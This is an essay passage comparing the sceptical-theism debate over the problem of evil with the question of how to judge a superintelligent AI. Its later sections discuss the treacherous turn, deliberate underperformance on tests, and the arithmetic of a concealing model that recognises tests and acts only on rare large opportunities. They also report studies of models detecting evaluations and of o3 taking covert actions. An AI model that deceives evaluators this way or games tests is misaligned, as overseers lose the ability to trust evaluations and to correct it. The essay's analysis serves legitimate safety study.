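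What listeners already know matters too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when listeners were unsure, language models were as persuasive with false claims as with true ones. The models were less persuasive with falsehoods when the listener was already confident of the truth. But people need advice most when they are unsure, and confidence was a poor guide to the truth, since 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence before the conversation were wrong.

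### Which claims can a weaker judge check?

Suppose a greater mind designs a bridge for a town and says it will carry 40 tonnes. The town's engineers can check this by parking lorries full of sand on the bridge. If the mind says its equations imply that the stress on every beam stays below a certain limit, it can supply a formal proof for a computer to check. The engineers would still have to judge whether the equations describe the real bridge.

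A claim that no cheaper design could carry as much would be harder to check, because showing the engineers one design wouldn't settle it. The mind could prove the claim only if somebody had defined exactly what counts as a design and what each part costs. The engineers might then use an interactive proof or a formal one. Without such a definition, they could ask a rival to look for a cheaper design. If the rival found one, they could check it and would know the claim was false. If it found nothing, they would have some evidence for the claim, provided the rival was capable and really wanted to win.

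Now suppose the mind says the bridge will make the town happier. The townspeople can't get a proof of this, and the result may take decades to appear. Two opposed advisers could still help by pointing to facts people can look up, such as what happened to house prices and traffic in a similar town. But when the advisers disagree about something nobody can look up, the townspeople can only judge by who sounds more convincing.

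A weaker judge can check a claim if she can trace it back to something she can verify, either herself or with a program she has good reason to trust. She could act only on claims like these, but she would have to ignore some good advice.

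## If a greater mind may have hidden reasons, what does its conduct show?

Proofs and debates can help us check what a greater mind says, but we would also want to know what sort of being it was. We usually judge this from conduct. If a man's acts look cruel, we infer that he is cruel, and if he has been kind for years, we expect him to stay kind. Both inferences become doubtful when he may have reasons we can't see. Philosophers of religion have examined this difficulty closely, because many believe in a being whose reasons might be far beyond our understanding.

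### The fawn in the forest fire

In a 1979 paper on the problem of evil, William Rowe described a fawn that is horribly burned in a fire started by lightning and suffers for five days before it dies. Rowe (2006) recalled in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* that nothing else he wrote had attracted nearly as much attention as the 1979 paper.

Suffering alone would not show that there is no God. A good parent lets a doctor give her baby a painful injection because it prevents something worse. But it is hard to think of anything that the fawn's agony could be good for. It doesn't result from the fawn's free will, and it doesn't improve the fawn's character. Perrine, in *Skeptical Theism*, an encyclopedia entry, analyses an argument that runs roughly as follows:

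1. If God exists, he permits an evil only when permitting it is necessary for some greater good or to prevent something worse.
2. After much thought, we can find nothing of that kind that would justify permitting the fawn's suffering.
3. So probably nothing would justify it.
4. So probably God does not exist.

Philosophers call the step from 2 to 3 a "noseeum" inference, after an insect so small that people usually feel its bite without seeing it. Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, objected to that step:

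1. We may say that something appears to be so only if things would probably look different to us were it not so.
2. If God had a reason to permit the fawn's suffering, things would probably look the same to us, because our understanding compares with God's as an infant's does with its parents'.
3. So we may not say that the suffering appears to have no justification.

Perrine illustrates the first premise with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it and says it is free of germs. The needle would look just as clean if it were covered in germs, so looking at it doesn't justify his claim.

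Replies like Wykstra's are known as sceptical theism, the view that human minds are too limited to judge whether God has good reasons for permitting an evil. An atheist can also accept this view, since it concerns only what we could expect to see if God existed.

The comparison with parents makes hidden reasons seem likely. More intelligent parents plan further ahead for their children, so more of their reasons concern a future that an infant can't foresee. However, a parent who can't explain an injection to a baby can still hold the baby's hand. Rowe argued that a loving God would at least comfort people whose suffering he could not explain, and many people seem to suffer without that comfort. Sceptical theists reply that God's silence may have a hidden purpose too. Nobody can refute this reply, but it would work whatever God did, so anyone who relies on it can't treat God's conduct as evidence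 for or against his goodness.

### How much does failing to find a reason prove?

Wykstra at first held that suffering should "not in the least" reduce anyone's confidence in God. Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, replied in 2003 that this cannot be right. If there is no reason, we are certain not to find one. If there is a reason, we fail to find it with some probability m. The likelihood ratio for our failure, in favour of there being no reason, is therefore

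1 / m.

If m is 0.9, the ratio is about 1.1, which is still evidence, though very weak. The ratio is exactly 1 only if we are certain to miss any reason there is. Almeida and Oppy thought it absurd to be so certain, since somebody might yet explain why God permits such things. They also imagined discovering trillions of intelligent beings on other planets, all living in unrelieved misery for no purpose anyone could think of. On Wykstra's original view, even that would not be evidence against God.

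Wykstra withdrew the claim in 1996. In later versions of his condition, our failure to see a reason is strong enough evidence to support a belief only if m is below 1/2, which means a likelihood ratio above 2. This position is more sensible because it accepts that Rowe has some evidence and disputes only how much.

Many weak pieces of evidence can add up, so the great amount of suffering that looks pointless might together be strong evidence against God. Perrine and Wykstra replied to this in 2014 with an example from astronomy. The daily sunrise is evidence against the theory that the Earth circles the Sun with one side always facing it. But once we drop that version, another thousand sunrises are not evidence against the version in which the Earth also spins. Similarly, the first few unexplained evils may rule out a God who always explains himself, but further ones don't count against a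 God who usually doesn't.

### Peppers and goods

An atheist can generalise from experience instead of appealing to appearances. Perrine imagines a gardener who has grown many kinds of hot pepper and never seen one flower in early spring. She can reasonably conclude that none does. Similarly, no good that we know of would justify the fawn's suffering, so perhaps no good at all would.

Michael Bergmann replied in 2001 with an argument that we can put in three steps:

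1. We may generalise from the goods we know to all the goods there are only if we have good reason to think that the ones we know are representative.
2. We have no good reason to think so, either about goods, about evils, or about which goods require permitting which evils.
3. So even if no good we know of would justify God in permitting the suffering, we may not conclude that none would.

Bergmann thinks we can't tell whether the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are. He thinks we may be like a gardener who has grown only habaneros and would be wrong to generalise from them to all peppers.

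The last part of Bergmann's second premise matters because we might know the good in question without seeing how the suffering serves it. A chess novice knows that a grandmaster is trying to win, yet many of her moves may seem to him unrelated to winning. But the novice gives a strange move the benefit of the doubt because the grandmaster has a record of winning games. Bergmann's premises defend God against one charge but supply no such record, so anyone who trusts God needs some other reason to.

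The philosopher Rob Lovering argued that every argument for God's existence relies at some point on what God would or would not do. If he is right and we can't judge what God would do, the arguments for God fail along with Rowe's argument against him.

### Should you free the child?

Suppose you are walking in the woods and find a small child whom somebody has tied to a tree. She is bleeding heavily and will soon die. Almost everyone would say that you must free her and call an ambulance. Almeida and Oppy set out the reasoning behind such decisions:

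1. I have a reason to intervene.
2. I have found no reason against intervening.
3. So there is no reason against it.
4. So, all things considered, I should intervene.

The step from 2 to 3 is another noseeum inference. If unknown goods might well justify God in letting the child die, they might well justify you in doing the same. The philosopher Scott Sehon concluded that a theist who takes this seriously should be "the victim of moral paralysis". (Bostrom's argument that someone who knows nothing about a superintelligence has no reason to steer its arrival has a similar form.)

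Bergmann and Michael Rea (2005) denied that Bergmann's view undermines ordinary morality. According to Perrine, one of their answers is that many theists believe God has commanded them to prevent suffering. These theists can obey without knowing what the suffering might achieve.

But believers have to decide which commands are really God's. Few think they must obey every command in every religious text, such as the one against cooking a goat in its mother's milk. A natural way to judge a command is to ask whether God would have any reason to give it. A sceptical theist can't consistently do that, because she would be inferring that God has no reason from the fact that she can't see one.

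A better answer distinguishes an evil from the permission of it. A parent may let her son neglect his homework because he can learn responsibility only if she leaves the choice to him. He could still learn it if he did the work and got a good mark. If God's reason is of this kind, then he wants us to be free to help, and helping does not defeat his purpose. This removes the paralysis, but it assumes we know roughly what kind of reason God has, which Bergmann's premises do not allow.

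Sceptical theists can also point out that nobody, religious or not, knows all the consequences of their actions. The child might grow up to cure a disease or start a war. We free her anyway, because we have no more reason to expect the unknown consequences to be bad than good. This reasoning seems right, but a strict follower of Bergmann may find it hard to accept. Bergmann says we can't tell whether the goods we know of are representative, so his follower can hardly assume that the unknown consequences cancel out. Theists also believe that if the child dies, God had a good reason to permit it, so they have less right than atheists to treat the unknown consequences as balanced.

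### Would a good being lie to us?

Erik Wielenberg extended the same doubt to God's word, arguing that if God might have hidden reasons to permit terrible suffering, he might also have hidden reasons to deceive us. The comparison with parents strengthens this doubt, since loving parents often tell small children comforting falsehoods.

Some critics conclude that a sceptical theist could not even know that the Earth is old, because God might have planted the evidence. This seems to go too far, since geologists learn the age of rocks by studying them, and Bergmann holds that we can know such things without first ruling out every possible deception. But his reply doesn't help with eternal bliss after death, which many religious people believe in only because they think God has revealed it. When a speaker's word is our only source, we have to know that the speaker is telling the truth.

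A superintelligence's motives likewise hardly matter when we can check what it says. When we have only its word, knowing that it means well is not enough reason to believe it, because a well-meaning being might judge that we were better off deceived.

With human experts, we often confine such doubts to one kind of inference. A patient may not know why his doctor orders a blood test, but if she asks for the deeds to his house, he won't suppose she has a medical reason beyond his understanding, because he knows roughly where her expertise ends. God's expertise has no such boundary, and neither would that of a mind that far exceeded us in practically every field. To confine our doubts about such minds, we would need a reason to expect hidden considerations in one area and not in another. Almeida and Oppy asked for a reason of this kind. It would have to support the claim that unknown goods justify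 God in standing by, without equally supporting the claim that they justify us.

### The treacherous turn

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher found the same dispute in the debate about artificial intelligence. An obvious way to find out whether a powerful machine is safe is to keep it in a simulated environment, cut off from the world, and release it only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an unfriendly machine would also behave well, because it would want to be let out, and would show its real goals only once it was too strong for people to stop. He called this the treacherous turn.

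Bostrom thought such a machine might also fail hard tests on purpose to seem less capable than it was. If its programmers inspected its inner workings, it might suspect this and adjust its thinking. It might even accept being switched off if it expected the programmers to replace it with a machine that had similar goals.

In both debates somebody infers what a being is like from what its conduct seems to show, and somebody else replies that a being so much cleverer than us may have reasons we can't see. Danaher admits three differences:

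- God is not merely more intelligent and powerful than we are. He has as much of both as any being could.
- Believers usually think that God made the whole universe, so everything in it is some evidence of his intentions. A machine made hardly any of what we see.
- Sceptical theists stop us inferring that a being is bad from acts that look bad, while Bostrom stops us inferring that a being is good from acts that look good.

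From the comparison Danaher drew two conclusions that point in opposite directions. The first is a reduction to absurdity:

1. If an idea commits us to absurd beliefs, we should abandon or revise it.
2. The treacherous turn commits us to absurd beliefs.
3. So we should abandon or revise it.

In support of the second premise, he pointed out that if a machine could hide its intelligence completely, one might already be doing so, perhaps Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. He also compared Bostrom with David Hume, who argued that we can't infer that the Sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it always has. Hume may be right in theory, but everybody rightly ignores his argument in daily life.

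The other conclusion is that Bostrom was not alarmed enough. If we should take such possibilities seriously, we should stop all research on artificial intelligence at once and hope that no machine has already made the turn. The benefits of the research would not be a reason to continue, because a machine with a harmful long-term plan might begin by being useful, just as the farmer began by feeding the chicken. Danaher thought the case for suspicion might even be stronger with a machine than with God, because a few tests in a box show us much less than a whole universe does. He did not choose between the two conclusions, but asked what standard people should use to decide which possibilities to take seriously.

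The comparison with Hume is unfair to Bostrom. The Sun has no motive to rise until we rely on it and then stop, but a machine that wants something its makers would forbid has a reason to behave well while they are watching, as an embezzler does during an audit.

Danaher's dilemma also becomes less severe once we separate how likely concealment was before any tests from how much the tests change that likelihood. If a perfect concealer would pass every test, passing leaves the odds of concealment unchanged, so it gives us neither reassurance nor new cause for alarm. In 2015 it was absurd to suspect Watson of biding its time because nothing about its design suggested that it could form such a plan, not because it had behaved well at quizzes.

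### How perfect is the concealment?

Suppose an honest machine passes every test, while a concealer passes each one with probability q, independently of the others. After n passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is

1 / q^n.

| How often the concealer slips | Ratio after 20 passes | Ratio after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Once in 1,000 tests | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Once in 100 tests | 1.2 | 2.7 |
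| Once in 10 tests | 8.2 | about 38,000 |

A deceptive machine that slips in one test out of ten has about a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 tests, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12. If we initially thought honesty and deception equally likely, 20 passes would make us about 89 per cent confident that the machine was honest. If a deceptive machine would never slip, we would still be 50 per cent confident after a million passes.

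In practice we wouldn't know which kind of concealer we might be facing. Suppose we start by giving honesty a probability of 1/2, a concealer that slips one time in ten 1/4, and a perfect concealer 1/4. After 20 passes the probability of honesty is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.25) = 0.64.

That figure can never exceed 2/3, however many more tests the machine passes. Once the tests have ruled out the clumsy concealer, we learn nothing from further passes, as with the thousandth sunrise in Perrine's example. To learn more, we would need a different kind of test, one that the perfect concealer could fail.

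Repeated testing can even make matters worse if the makers retrain the machine every time it fails. The version that finally passes may have become honest, or it may have become better at hiding. The makers would have to know how the retraining works to judge which was more likely.

A concealer slips when it fails to recognise a test and takes what it believes to be a real opportunity. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, and takes half of the opportunities that it believes are real, it slips in

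(1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1

of all tests. If it recognises 98 per cent, it slips in only one test in a hundred. It could do better still by behaving well whenever there was any chance of a test, but then it would also behave well most of the time in ordinary use. For people who depend on it from day to day, that would be nearly as good as honesty. The danger would lie in the rare opportunity so large that it was worth the risk of a trap.

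### Models that recognise tests

When Danaher wrote, nobody had much evidence about whether machines could tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests. Given one record from a test and one from ordinary use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the people in the study scored 92 per cent. Both models and people did better on records of an AI agent carrying out a task than on records of chats. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current ones would do.

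A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Later in 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often OpenAI's model o3 took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Special training cut the rate from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 kinds of test. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test, and further experiments indicated that this suspicion made covert actions less frequent. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model believing it was being tested.

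The agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised they were being tested and, according to METR, were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

These findings are evidence that some AI models' conduct in tests is not representative of their conduct elsewhere, so it is reasonable to suspect that a low rate of misbehaviour in tests understates the rate in ordinary use. Bergmann made a weaker claim, that we have no good reason to think our sample of goods is representative.

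These results are much weaker evidence of a treacherous turn. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, but few of them are hiding a larger plan. A model may behave better in what looks like a test simply because training rewarded good behaviour in similar situations. The models were also bad at hiding what they were doing. Before the special training, o3 took covert actions in about one test in eight, and it often wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested where researchers could read it. For a model like that, the likelihood ratio is well above 1, and we can learn a good deal from testing.

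A more capable model might give itself away less often and write down less of its reasoning. Bostrom thought there might be a brief period when a machine had begun to think of deceiving its makers but had not yet learned to hide the thought. Researchers who want to see how concealment begins have to study machines during that period, because they can never give a later machine a real chance to seize power. They can only simulate one, and the simulation would have to fool a machine that may be smarter than they are.
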